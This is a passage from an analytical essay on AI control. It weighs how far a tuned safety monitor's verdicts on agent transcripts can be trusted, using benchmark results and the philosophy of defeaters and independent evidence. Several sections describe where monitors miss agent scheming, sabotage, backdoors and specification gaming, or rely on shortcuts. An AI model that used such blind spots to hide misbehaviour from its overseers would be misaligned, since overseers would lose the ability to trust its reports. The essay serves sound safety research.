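Choosing a prompt gives a monitor fewer opportunities to learn shortcuts than training its weights does. Storf and colleagues tuned their monitors on synthetic transcripts, then tested them on the staged sabotage described earlier, in which agents ran real code. Two generators, STRIDE and Gloom, produced 1,000 synthetic transcripts each. In STRIDE, one language model writes an entire transcript and revises it until a second model rates it as realistic. In Gloom, one model plays the agent and another simulates the results of the agent's actions.

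They measured performance with a partial AUC, which covers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 20%, since no team could check the alarms from a monitor that exceeded that rate. They rescaled the result so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0.1. The best of the 45 combinations of prompt and model scored 0.866 on the sabotage test when they used STRIDE to choose it, and 0.853 when they used Gloom. Prompts that ranked higher on the synthetic transcripts mostly did better on the test too. The gains from this light tuning therefore carried over to the test, even though the tuning used no transcripts from the test environments.

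Heavier tuning, whether revising prompts by hand or rewriting them automatically, usually gave no significant improvement over the best existing prompt and sometimes made the test score worse. The one clear exception was revision by hand on STRIDE, which helped. On Gloom, revising a minimal prompt improved the test score, but revising the best prompt from the search did not. After reading the transcripts that the monitors got wrong, Storf and colleagues concluded that the later changes increasingly exploited quirks of the synthetic data.

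They call this overfitting, but the evidence is weaker than in the fine-tuning experiments, and most of the differences were small. The automatic optimisers also maximised the number of correct yes-or-no verdicts at a fixed threshold, while the final measure was partial AUC, which may explain some of their disappointing results.

Storf and colleagues also tuned a monitor on 1,000 transcripts that were not in the test but came from the sandbox environments. It scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), no better than the monitors tuned on synthetic transcripts. This suggests that the synthetic data was not the main obstacle, since tuning on realistic transcripts should have helped if it had been. However, the tuning was fairly brief and covered only some of the environments in the test.

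Storf and colleagues also tried fine-tuning an open model, Kimi K2.6. Choosing the best of 15 prompts raised its partial AUC by 0.19 over the untuned version, and none of the heavier methods, including fine-tuning, improved on that significantly. In AutoMonitor-Bench, by contrast, fine-tuning changed the error rates enormously in both directions. Storf and colleagues used 2,000 training transcripts, while Yang and colleagues used more than 150,000 cases. Storf and colleagues also had scheming in both their training and test cases. Either difference could explain the milder result, but we can't tell which from a single trial with one set of training settings.

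### Training that carried over

Fine-tuning can also help a monitor with cases it hasn't seen. In AutoMonitor-Bench, the monitor trained on the whole collection missed 70% of specification gaming in code, but it became considerably more useful on specification gaming in ordinary questions and answers. There, its false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 2%, while its miss rate barely changed, from 33% to 35%. The likelihood ratio of an alarm rose from about 6 to about 33, and an all-clear was as informative as before.

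The largest gains are in *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a monitor to judge the same situation in different formats. A language model rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets, so that one case might appear as a user's request, an assistant's reply, a longer conversation, a record of an agent's actions, and a record of several agents working together. The training rewarded the monitor for labelling each version correctly and for forming similar internal representations of versions of the same case. It also penalised the monitor for being more confident than its accuracy justified.

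They tested the monitor, UniGuard, before and after this training on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats. Their measure was F1, which combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

| Benchmark | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench (long records of agents' actions) | 9.8 | 66.4 |
| PolicyGuardBench (behaviour judged by given rules) | 4.3 | 64.8 |
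| DynaBench (rules that users can define) | 56.7 | 74.9 |

On eight tests in formats the original monitor already handled, the tuned monitor's average F1 score (on a scale of 0 to 100) changed by only 0.35 points, so the training had not eroded its earlier abilities. Its confidence scores also became much more reliable. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from about 43 points to 8. This helps in practice because a company can use the scores to send doubtful cases to a person.

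Most of the improvement seems to have come from variety in the training cases. When Pham and colleagues trained the monitor only to give correct labels, its average F1 on the three benchmarks rose from about 24 to 56. The full method, which added other goals, reached 69. The result is less surprising given that records of agents' actions contributed the most of any training format. ATBench lays out its records differently, but the monitor had already learnt from the same kind of material.

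F1 leaves some doubt about how good the trained monitor is. If half the cases in a test are unsafe, a monitor that flags every case has an F1 of 66.7, about what UniGuard scored on ATBench. The very low scores before training suggest that the original monitor flagged almost nothing, so part of the gain could come from flagging more. Separate miss and false-alarm rates would show whether it did. Pham and colleagues also claim only that the monitor can handle new formats, not that it can handle kinds of harm missing from its training.

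### Whether the new cases were simply harder

A monitor may do worse on unseen cases because those cases are harder for any monitor. This is the main explanation other than tuning that such experiments have not ruled out. In a study by Recht and colleagues, image classifiers lost accuracy on new images mostly because those images were slightly harder. New cases can also have less reliable labels, which lowers every monitor's score.

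A comparison with the untuned version helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a tuned monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour on its test and 30% on new cases, and that before tuning it missed 40% on the test. If the untuned version missed 65% of the new cases, tuning lowered the miss rate by 35 points on both, and the new cases are just harder. If it missed 30% of the new cases, tuning achieved nothing there. If it missed only 10%, tuning did harm. The tuned monitor's drop from one set to the other is 25 points in all three situations, so the drop alone can't distinguish them. (All of this assumes that the false-alarm rates stayed the same, which AutoMonitor-Bench shows is a risky assumption.)

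In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the untuned model was about equally bad at detecting insecure code and gaming in code, so an existing difference in difficulty can't explain the huge gap between them after training. Gaming may still be harder to learn, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is, because Yang and colleagues didn't train the model on it. Other untuned models also did poorly on gaming. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, missed 21% of specification gaming and flagged 55% of the harmless counterparts.

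A probe can't detect anything until it is trained, so there is no untuned version to compare it with. Fomin instead compared results on the same dataset with and without that dataset in training, which keeps the difficulty roughly constant, although the two sets of prompts came from the same source and were not identical. Wang and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison: their probes recognised at most 31% of HarmBench when trained without it, while probes trained on part of HarmBench recognised about 99% of the rest.

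That check shows that the prompts are easy for a probe trained on HarmBench. Such a probe can also learn the dataset's style, so the harm itself may still be hard to recognise. Much of the 99% may come from shortcuts like this, in which case it was never a fair estimate of how well the probe could do on other data.

PolicyGuard-4B, a monitor built to detect violations of given rules, had an F1 of 87.6 on the benchmark made for that purpose but only 7.1 on ATBench, according to Pham and colleagues. A monitor built for records of agents' actions scored 71.1 on ATBench, so its cases are not impossibly hard. In the experiment by Storf and colleagues, by contrast, difficulty does seem a good explanation for the plateau, since even tuning on transcripts from the test's own environments did not raise the score.

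Whatever caused the gap, a monitor that misses 70% of some kind of misbehaviour gives the person with the two transcripts the same reason to doubt an all-clear today. The cause matters when they look for something better. If the cases are hard for every monitor, replacing this one won't help much, and people will have to read more of the transcripts themselves. If the training was too narrow, a monitor trained on more varied cases might catch what this one misses.

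## Whether the discovery counts against the verdict or only against its support

The person with the two transcripts still has to decide what to believe about each. Learning that the monitor was tuned to pass its test is usually not a reason to think its verdicts are wrong, so it does not suggest that the flagged transcript is harmless or that the cleared one is harmful. The philosophy of evidence distinguishes evidence against a conclusion from evidence that weakens the support for it, and the tuning is usually the second kind.

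In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, the philosopher John Pollock describes a reasoning program that can withdraw its conclusions when it learns more. A defeater is a reason that takes away the support for a conclusion, and the program recognises two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If you conclude that an object is red because it looks red, the owner telling you that it is white is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't guarantee the conclusion. If you learn that red lights are shining on the object, its looking red is now weak evidence that it is red, because a white object would look red too. But you have no new reason to think it isn't red, because a red object would also look red under those lights.

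Defeat can also be partial, reducing support without removing it (McGrath 2021, *Undercutting Defeat*). In McGrath's example, you read a BuzzFeed report that an official got someone to lie under oath, then learn that the reporters relied on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter. The report is now weaker evidence, but the official is no more likely to be innocent than before you read the report.

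### Where the tuning breaks the chain

Someone who trusts an all-clear because of the monitor's test score reasons in three steps:

1. The monitor did well on its test, so it is reliable in use.
2. The monitor is reliable and it cleared this transcript, so the transcript is harmless.
3. The transcript is harmless, so the watched system behaved well.

Learning that the monitor was tuned gives us reason to doubt the inference from its score to its reliability. It usually weakens that inference without destroying it, as the earlier figures for tuned monitors showed. Other discoveries would cast doubt on later steps in the reasoning. A reliable monitor may be wrong about a transcript in a language it handles badly. And if a fault in the logging software lost part of the agent's work, a harmless transcript doesn't show that the agent behaved well. All of these are undercutting defeaters. If an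 engineer reads the cleared transcript and finds a backdoor, that is a rebutting defeater, and the monitor may still be as reliable as its score suggested, since even a reliable monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour.

Without the score, the person relies on their other evidence about the monitor. Suppose they know that similar monitors miss about 40% of misbehaviour and flag about 10% of harmless cases. At a base rate of 1%, an alarm then means a 5.7% chance of misbehaviour, and an all-clear means a 0.45% chance. If they have no reason to think the monitor can tell good behaviour from bad, both verdicts have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of misbehaviour returns to the base rate of 1%.

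Undercutting can at most return the probability of misbehaviour to 1%, down from 32% after an alarm or up from 0.05% after an all-clear. It can't turn an all-clear into evidence of misbehaviour.

A person who ignores the alarm completely will be 99% sure that the flagged transcript is harmless, because they already knew that misbehaviour is rare. This may look like believing the opposite of the verdict, but they held the same view before the monitor ran. Pollock's program reasons the same way about an object called Fred, which looks red at first. The program is then given the information that it is viewing Fred through blue-tinted glasses, and later Fred looks blue. The glasses defeat the inference that Fred has turned blue, so the program returns to the conclusion that Fred is red, which is based on the earlier look and not on the glasses.

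The person also keeps any reasons for the verdict that don't depend on the monitor's reliability. Some monitors, such as those built by Storf and colleagues, write out their reasoning. If an alarm quotes the line of code that gives an agent administrator rights, a reviewer can check that line, and how the monitor was built no longer matters. An all-clear can't be checked this way, because no single line shows that a transcript contains no backdoor.

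McGrath points out that one fact can be both a rebutting and an undercutting defeater. The tuning is arguably both when the claim is that the monitor's miss rate is 5%. Tuning tends to make test results look too good, so it is a reason to think the true rate is higher, as well as a reason to stop relying on the 5% figure. When the claim is the monitor's verdict on a particular transcript, the tuning is normally only an undercutting defeater.

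### When the builder wanted a particular answer

The person can learn more from the tuning if it also lets them predict which way the monitor will err. Suppose a company that sells an AI agent tunes the agent's monitor until it almost never raises an alarm, and the tuned monitor misses 90% of misbehaviour and flags only 0.1% of harmless cases. An all-clear from this monitor is nearly worthless, since it lowers the probability of misbehaviour only from 1% to 0.9%. But an alarm raises it to about 50%, compared with 32% for the original monitor. Someone who knows which answer the builder wanted should discount that answer and take the opposite answer seriously.

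Even here, an all-clear is not evidence of misbehaviour. For that, the monitor would have to clear misbehaviour more often than it clears harmless behaviour, which happens only if

miss rate + false-alarm rate > 1

An all-clear is evidence of misbehaviour only if the monitor flags a smaller share of misbehaviour than of harmless cases. A monitor that misses all misbehaviour and flags 2% of harmless cases barely meets this condition, and its all-clear raises the probability of misbehaviour from 1% to only 1.02%. An all-clear can raise that probability by much only if the monitor also raises many false alarms. Some of the probes that Wang and colleagues tested flagged a smaller share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones. Someone who knew that a monitor was doing this on the cases at hand should move towards the opposite of its verdict.

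Knowing the direction of a bias is more useful when a monitor gives graded scores. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat is Object-Independent*, imagines Ron, a Republican, and Don, a Democrat. Each thinks his own party's candidate is likely, but not very likely, to win the presidency. Both then learn that they tend to be too pessimistic about political outcomes they want. Each should become more confident that his candidate will win. Similarly, if a builder tuned a monitor to keep its suspicion scores low, a 4 out of 10 might mean what a 7 would mean from an unbiased monitor. Someone using the monitor should then correct the score upwards instead of ignoring it.

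### Whether people must know what they relied on

Philosophers disagree about whether an undercutting defeater can work on someone who has no belief, or a false one, about where their conclusion came from. Scott Sturgeon argues that it can't. In McGrath's version of Sturgeon's example, a milk taster thinks she judges milk by taste but really judges it by smell. She concludes that a batch is fine, then gets misleading information that she is hallucinating the smell. On Pollock's definition, this defeats her reason for thinking the milk is fine. Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing it because, as far as she knows, smell had nothing to do with her judgement. According to Sturgeon, undercutting requires her to believe both that a source is untrustworthy and that her conclusion comes from it.

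McGrath agrees about the milk taster but thinks conclusions that people infer from other beliefs are different. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. The pollster infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican, then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. The inference is now unreasonable because the answers don't show how people will vote, and the pollster can see this without any beliefs about their own mind.

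Reading a monitor's verdict is much more like reading a poll than smelling milk, because the reader infers what the watched system did from what the monitor reported. McGrath's account therefore seems to fit the person with the two transcripts, who in any case knows where the verdicts came from.

The dispute matters more for people who don't know the monitor's background. Suppose a reviewer has acted on its verdicts for a year without hearing of the test, and now learns that the builder tuned the monitor to pass it. The reviewer now knows that the score is weak evidence and that the monitor may be overfitted. On McGrath's account, the score's weakness as evidence doesn't affect the reviewer's conclusions, because the reviewer never inferred anything from the score. The possible overfitting does affect them, because it is a reason to doubt that an all-clear shows a transcript to be harmless.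 Sturgeon's view leads to the same result, since the reviewer believes that their conclusions came from the monitor but has no such belief about the test.

The two accounts differ when a reviewer has forgotten how they reached a conclusion. For example, a reviewer might rely on the monitor's all-clears to conclude that an agent is safe, but later falsely remember reading the transcripts. Sturgeon's view implies that learning that the monitor is bad doesn't defeat this conclusion. McGrath thinks it does, because people are answerable for the grounds they actually have. McGrath's answer seems better here, since a false memory of reading the transcripts doesn't make the all-clears any more accurate.

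Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, defends a view close to Sturgeon's but doesn't require people to have their sources in mind. When you read the time from your watch, you are committed to the claim that the watch is reliable, even if you wouldn't think about that until someone questioned you. Undercutting defeaters work by challenging commitments like this one. The reviewer might therefore depend on the test without having heard of it. They might say, if asked why they trust the monitor, that the company must have checked it properly. If the tuned test was the only check, the news takes away that reason too.

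Melis's answer about the reviewer with the false memory depends on the theory of justification. If a belief can be justified by grounds the person isn't aware of, the news defeats the justification that came from the all-clears, even though the reviewer can't tell. If justification requires awareness of the grounds, the all-clears never gave any, so the news has no justification to defeat.

*The no defeater clause* deals partly with normative defeaters, which philosophers usually understand as reasons for doubt that someone ought to have had. If it was a reviewer's job to ask how the builder had tested the monitor, not knowing about the tuning may not excuse the reviewer for trusting the verdict.

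### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Both DiPaolo and McGrath distinguish undercutting from higher-order defeat, in which people get evidence that their own belief came from a faulty process. DiPaolo's main example is Andy, a pilot flying to Hawaii. She calculates that she has fuel for another 15,000 miles and 11,000 miles left to fly, and correctly concludes that she has enough. Air traffic control then warns her that a lack of oxygen has probably distorted her reasoning without her noticing. Her figures still imply that she has enough fuel, but it seems irrational for her to stay as confident as before.

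DiPaolo describes two differences between this warning and the red light. The warning suggests that Andy's belief was irrational from the start, while someone who learns about a red light did nothing wrong by trusting their eyes earlier. Andy should also reconsider whichever conclusion she reached about having enough fuel, while someone who learns about the red light has a reason to reconsider only if they thought the wall was red.

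The news about the monitor is like the red light in that the person who trusted the verdicts may have reasoned perfectly well from what they knew. But like Andy's warning, it can weaken both alarms and all-clears. DiPaolo claims only that standard cases divide in this way, and faulty instruments look like an exception. Learning that a thermometer is broken gives you a reason to doubt its reading whether it shows 10 degrees or 30. The tuning is still best understood as an undercutting defeater, because the fault lies in the monitor and not in the person's thinking.

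The news could also be higher-order evidence for the reviewer who had never heard of the test. They may realise that they trusted the monitor for a year without asking whether anyone had checked it. That is a reason to reconsider other conclusions they reached the same way, including ones based on different monitors.

Some philosophers deny that evidence like Andy's should change the original belief at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version in which pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. One side says that the pilot should remain confident about the fuel, since the oxygen in her blood has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. The other says that her confidence should match her expected reliability, which is 50%. We can assess a monitor without settling this dispute. The monitor's reliability determines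 how strongly its verdict supports a conclusion, so even someone on the first side can accept that the tuning matters.

### When the monitor's history stops mattering

Suppose you buy a watch from a maker with a poor reputation. You compare it with a time signal every day for a year and find that it always loses two seconds a day. It will probably lose two seconds tomorrow too, and knowing the maker's reputation doesn't improve that prediction.

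The same is true of a monitor whose error rates in use are known. Write M for misbehaviour, V for the verdict, E for the monitor's actual error rates on the cases in question and T for the fact that the builder tuned it. Then

P(M | V, E, T) = P(M | V, E)

The tuning mattered only as a clue to the monitor's error rates, so once we know the rates, we no longer need the clue. Philosophers and statisticians say that the error rates "screen off" the tuning. Pollock's reasoning program treats perception similarly. Its rule for doubting a perception depends on the probability that such a perception is accurate in the present circumstances, and has no separate term for how the perceiver became unreliable.

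The equation holds for the true error rates, but in practice people have only estimates from a sample. Suppose one person thinks the monitor has a 50% chance of being sound, while another, who hasn't heard about the tuning, thinks the chance is 90%. Both assume the monitor is either sound and misses 5% of misbehaviour, or overfitted and misses 60%. Auditors then find some misbehaviour in the monitor's actual traffic and check how much of it the monitor caught.

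| Result of the audit | Misbehaviour after an all-clear, starting from a 50% chance that the monitor is sound | Starting from a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0.33% | 0.11% |
| Caught 2 of 2 cases | 0.14% | 0.06% |
| Caught 9 of 10 cases | 0.05% | 0.05% |

After two cases, the person who knows about the tuning still thinks the risk is more than twice as high as the other person does. After ten, they nearly agree. Agreement will take longer in a real audit, because the true miss rate could be many values other than 5% or 60%. One miss in ten cases is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so knowing about the tuning remains useful for longer than the table suggests.

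The history can also become useful again when conditions change. The monitor that Yang and colleagues trained on insecure code caught all of it but missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Suppose 95% of the misbehaviour in one month is insecure code and 5% is gaming. An audit of that month would find a miss rate of about 4%. If the two kinds later became equally common, the miss rate would rise to 43%. Someone could not predict this rise from the audit result alone, but might if they also knew what the builder trained the monitor on.

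An average can hide the same problem within a single month. If the transcript shows an agent that could have gamed its task, 4% is the wrong miss rate for that case, and the monitor's training is a reason to suspect this. For the audit to make the monitor's history irrelevant to this verdict, it would have to measure the monitor's errors on cases of this kind.

People may also discount a verdict twice for the same fault. Suppose a large audit shows that a monitor misses 30% of misbehaviour and flags 2% of harmless cases, so the risk after an all-clear is 0.31%. Someone then remembers the tuning and allows for a 50% chance that the miss rate is really 60%. This raises the average miss rate to 45% and the risk to 0.46%. But if tuning caused some of the misses, the audit's 30% already includes them. A similar mistake is to use the experiments on other tuned monitors to choose the 50%, then cite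 them as a further reason for doubt.

A separate fault should lower trust further. For example, if the developer later trains the watched system to set off fewer alarms, the old audit doesn't measure the effect of that training, so the person should trust an all-clear less than before, however thorough the audit was.

### Whether a correct verdict gives knowledge

So far, only the monitor's accuracy has mattered. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that accuracy isn't enough to justify trust. Vandenburgh's main example is a program that detects Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The x-rays of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections, and the program learnt to tell them apart partly by the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. It might still be right about most patients, but partly for the wrong reason.

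Philosophers often compare such cases to a stopped clock. If the clock shows 8:14 and you happen to look at it at 8:14, your belief about the time is true, but you don't know the time. One explanation is that knowledge must be safe, meaning that you couldn't easily have formed the same belief and been wrong. Your belief isn't safe, because if you had looked a minute later, you would still have believed it was 8:14.

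A monitor's verdict is safe if the same verdict would be correct in similar situations where the monitor would give it. High accuracy doesn't guarantee safety. As Vandenburgh notes, if a disease affects 2% of patients, a program that rarely detects it will be right about nearly all of them, even if its answers have little to do with the disease. Likewise, a monitor that cleared every transcript would be right 99% of the time at our base rate, but nobody could learn from it that a particular transcript was harmless.

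Which situations count as similar depends on where people use the program. Suppose a program diagnoses Covid well but mistakes SARS, another respiratory disease, for Covid. Its correct Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, but in a hospital with many SARS patients even the correct ones are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. Vandenburgh suggests that a situation counts as similar if its probability, given the program's output, is above some threshold.

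On this suggestion, an alarm in the running example is unsafe even if the monitor's error rates are as good as its test indicated. Two alarms in three come from harmless transcripts, so a harmless case is always a nearby possibility. An all-clear is less likely to be wrong, with a chance of 0.05% if the monitor is sound and about 0.6% if it misses 60% of misbehaviour. Whether it is safe depends on where we put the threshold, and Vandenburgh doesn't give a figure.

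Whether a monitor meets the condition, tuned or not, therefore depends on how it behaves in similar cases, and the tuning is only a clue to that. We can sometimes check more directly by changing only what the monitor is meant to detect. Wang and colleagues made harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, and their probes still flagged most of the altered prompts. If such harmless prompts are common where people use the probe, even its correct alarms are unsafe.

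Evidence that a monitor uses a shortcut doesn't settle the matter either. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to say whether x is 0 or 1 and also receives an irrelevant number, y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. The irrelevant number affects the calculation, but the answer is always right, so it is safe. Some of the shortcuts that Fomin found in probes might be harmless in the same way, though the probes' losses on unfamiliar datasets show that something they relied on was not.

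Vandenburgh also argues that a program need only cope with the changes and attacks that are likely where people use it. Someone could fool a driver by lining a road with fake barns, but on an ordinary road, the driver can still know that a building is a barn. This standard creates a problem for a monitor that looks for scheming. If the watched system is honest, carefully hidden misbehaviour is a remote possibility and an all-clear may well be safe, but if the system is a schemer, such misbehaviour could easily occur and the same all-clear is unsafe. Whether the person can learn from the monitor that the system behaved well therefore depends partly on whether the system is a schemer, which is what they wanted the monitor to help them find out.

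Not everyone who uses a monitor needs knowledge. Vandenburgh's standard is for trust that lets people believe an output and act on it without looking further. An alarm with a 32% chance of being right is a good reason to read a transcript, even though nobody yet knows that the system misbehaved. The standard fits better when an all-clear lets an agent's code go into use without anyone reading it.

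## Whether trust must wait for independent evidence

A person who can no longer rely on the tuned score may have no other evidence for or against the monitor. They can stop trusting it until someone shows that it works, or keep trusting it until someone shows that it doesn't. Philosophers face the same choice about beliefs that people seem to hold only because of where they grew up or how their species evolved.

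### Guilty or innocent by default

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, formulates a rule for each option. The rules are about a person's own beliefs, but they are easy to restate for a monitor:

- strict rule: withdraw trust unless you have good independent reason to think the monitor is reliable
- lenient rule: withdraw trust only if you have good independent reason to think the monitor is unreliable

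A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on whatever is in doubt. Under the strict rule, we need an independent reason to trust a belief before we rely on it, so the belief is "guilty until proven innocent", as Vavova puts it in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*. Under the lenient rule, we can rely on the belief until we have an independent reason to distrust it.

Someone who learns only that the builder tuned the monitor to its test should often stop trusting it under the strict rule, but can keep trusting it under the lenient one. If the score was their only reason to trust the monitor, it is hardly a good reason after heavy tuning, because a pass then raises the chance that the monitor is reliable only from 50% to 52%. The lenient rule still allows trust because tuning often improves a monitor, and nothing they have learnt shows that this one is unreliable.

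| What the person knows | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever tested the monitor | Withdraw trust | Keep trusting |
| Its builder tuned it to the only test it has passed | Withdraw trust | Keep trusting |
| Its builder tuned it, and it then did well on a fresh test | Keep trusting | Keep trusting |
| Its training taught it to miss the kind of misbehaviour it now has to catch | Withdraw trust | Withdraw trust |

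The lenient rule depends on the difference between merely possible and probable error. In Vavova's main example, you watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, and they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work and that you were lucky to see it. Someone could have primed the experimenters too, but they have no evidence of it and can keep their beliefs.

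The 50% chance of overfitting in the running example could be either kind of doubt. If an auditor has found that half of this builder's tuned monitors fail in use, the person is like the participant, and both rules call for less trust. If the 50% only means that the person has no idea whether the monitor is overfitted, the lenient rule doesn't apply. That difference is hard to justify, because the risk of misbehaviour after an all-clear is 0.33% in both cases. The source of the 50% affects how quickly new evidence should change it, but not how safe today's transcript is.

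Vavova prefers the lenient rule because the strict one leads to scepticism about almost everything. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we had to set aside all our senses, we would have nothing to test them with. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, finds it plausible that people are entitled to some default trust in their own thinking, since they can't base beliefs on a source they have no right to trust. Neither argument applies to a monitor, because people can set it aside and still read transcripts, and they can think without trusting it.

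Even the lenient rule sometimes calls for doubt without direct evidence of a fault. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of the facts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen thought the two schools were equally good, and one side had to be wrong, so Vavova concludes that he should have become less confident. Likewise, suppose two equally skilled builders tune monitors to different tests, and the monitors give opposite verdicts on 20% of a company's transcripts. One monitor is wrong about each of those transcripts, so their overall error rates must total at least 20%. Without a reason to prefer either builder, the company should trust both monitors less.

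Vavova then imagines that everything else Cohen believes rests on the disputed distinction. If he set it aside, he would have nothing left to judge it by, and the strict rule would still require him to doubt it. Vavova counts this against the strict rule. Unlike Cohen, a company that knows about its agents only through its monitor could get independent evidence by paying someone to read transcripts. Under the lenient rule, it could keep trusting the monitor as long as it avoided collecting that evidence. The strict rule therefore seems the better starting point for monitors, provided people who withdraw trust still use what they know about similar monitors.

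### What an independent assessment can use

Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, proposes an independence principle: when people have evidence that their thinking about something may be unreliable, they must assess its reliability without relying on that same thinking. Christensen motivates it with the example of a medical resident who calculates a drug dose after 27 hours awake. It would be irrational for the resident to reason that the patient's chart supports this dose, so tiredness can't have affected the calculation. That reasoning begs the question even if the dose is correct. The equivalent mistake with a monitor is to argue that it must be working because it cleared a harmless transcript, when the only evidence that the transcript is harmless is that the monitor cleared it.

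The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that we don't need a special principle, because people should always consider all their evidence, and evidence of tiredness is part of it. Christensen replies with two maths problems. In the first, the examiners have assigned the right answers to five letters at random, so before reading the question a student thinks there is a 20% chance that C is right. The question is 2.5 × (9 − 3), and C is 15. Once the student has done the sum, the 20% hardly matters. In the second, the student gets 15 and then learns that they have taken a drug that makes people get four in five such sums wrong while feeling clear-headed. Their confidence should then fall to about 20%, although the sum still proves that the answer is 15. The rule that people should consider all their evidence doesn't explain why the sum outweighs the statistic only in the first case. The independence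 principle does, because it doesn't let the drugged student use the sum as evidence that they can do sums reliably.

People can still use facts about how they reached a conclusion. Suppose you and a friend who is equally good at mathematics take a test that sometimes includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You reject C as a decoy and your friend chooses it. You can stay confident, because someone who seems to have spotted a decoy is usually right. According to Christensen, the mathematics that made C look like a decoy gives you no additional reason to dismiss your friend. If the test also included correct answers designed to look like decoys, and your friend had been right in half of such disagreements, your mathematics would be the same but you could no longer dismiss your friend.

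This applies to monitors that explain their verdicts. If alarms that quote a specific line of code have usually been right, such a quotation is a reason to take a new alarm more seriously. The monitor's claim that the line is dangerous is not further evidence that the monitor works. A reviewer who checks the line and finds it dangerous does provide such evidence.

It is much harder to say how much people must set aside. One piece of evidence can bear on both the conclusion and the reliability of whoever reached it. In Christensen's example, you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads and get different answers. If you know that your friend is bad at sums with 7s, and the bill contains three 7s, you shouldn't ignore the figures when you judge who is more likely to be right. Similarly, someone assessing a monitor's verdict shouldn't ignore the transcript completely, because it might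 be in a language that the monitor handles badly.

The relevant evidence often has no clear boundary either. In a dispute about what killed the dinosaurs, findings from geology, biology and astronomy all matter. Christensen is inclined to set aside all direct support for the disputed claim and keep facts about how people reached it, but isn't confident this will always work.

The person should certainly set aside a tuned monitor's score. If the team that tuned it also labelled the test cases, the person may have to set aside those labels too, along with any new test the team labels in the same way. But the person can't set aside every idea of what counts as misbehaviour, because then they couldn't tell from any result whether the monitor was good or bad. Vavova argues similarly that we can't work out whether our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken if we can't assume anything about what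 is right or wrong.

Sometimes people don't know which piece of evidence the problem affects. Barnett, in *Higher-Order Defeat in Realist Moral Epistemology*, argues that a doubt about some unidentified piece of evidence can't undercut the evidence you are relying on, even if the two are the same. That may be right if the doubt could be about anything, but it seems too strong when there are only a few candidates. Suppose a builder admits to heavy tuning on one of three tests, each equally likely to be the one affected, and you were relying on the monitor's pass on one of them. With the earlier figures for tuned and untuned monitors, the chance that this monitor is reliable falls from 90% to 72%.

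### A monitor that vouches for itself

Without an independence requirement, a monitor's own verdicts could count as evidence that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In an example by Jonathan Vogel, a driver who has never checked her fuel gauge sees that it reads full and concludes that the tank is full. She then concludes that the gauge was right, because its reading matches what she now believes about the tank. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has learnt nothing about its reliability, because she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck on full.

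The philosopher Stewart Cohen pointed out that this problem threatens any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. The lenient rule allows this. If we may trust the monitor by default, we may conclude that the 1,000 transcripts it cleared are harmless, and it then seems to have been right 1,000 times. To block this, people who accept the lenient rule must require evidence in the monitor's favour to be independent, as well as evidence against it. The monitor's verdicts are certain to match themselves whether or not it is reliable, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1.

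Companies are more likely to bootstrap by accident, when they use a monitor to label data. Suppose an overfitted monitor labels a set of transcripts that includes 1,000 cases of misbehaviour and flags only 400 of them. The company then tunes a second monitor to these labels and tests it against them. If the second monitor reproduces the labels perfectly, its measured miss rate is zero, but its true miss rate is 60%. It would also score zero if the first monitor had labelled everything correctly, so the company can't tell from the score whether the labels were right.

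Running a monitor twice on the same transcript can still expose some faults. If the two verdicts differ, one of them is wrong. Agreement rules out only that kind of randomness, since the monitor may make the same mistake both times.

### What a bad origin shows

Arguments of the form "you only believe that because…" are called debunking arguments. The best-known ones are about evolution and morality. Evolution shaped our moral beliefs by favouring those that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true, so we supposedly have no right to hold them. Someone could similarly argue that tuning favours whatever helps a monitor pass its test, whether or not it also helps the monitor catch misbehaviour.

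Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) show in *Debunking Debunking* that a bad origin isn't enough by itself to make a belief unjustified. In their example, a random cosmic event gives a child called Gabby the unshakeable belief that ripe Gala apples are red. She later sees many ripe Gala apples, all red, and then learns where her belief came from. Her belief is still justified because the apples she has seen support it, even though seeing them never influenced her. Similarly, suppose a company adopted a monitor because of a tuned score and kept it out of habit. The company's trust in the monitor is justified if independent checks have since shown that it works.

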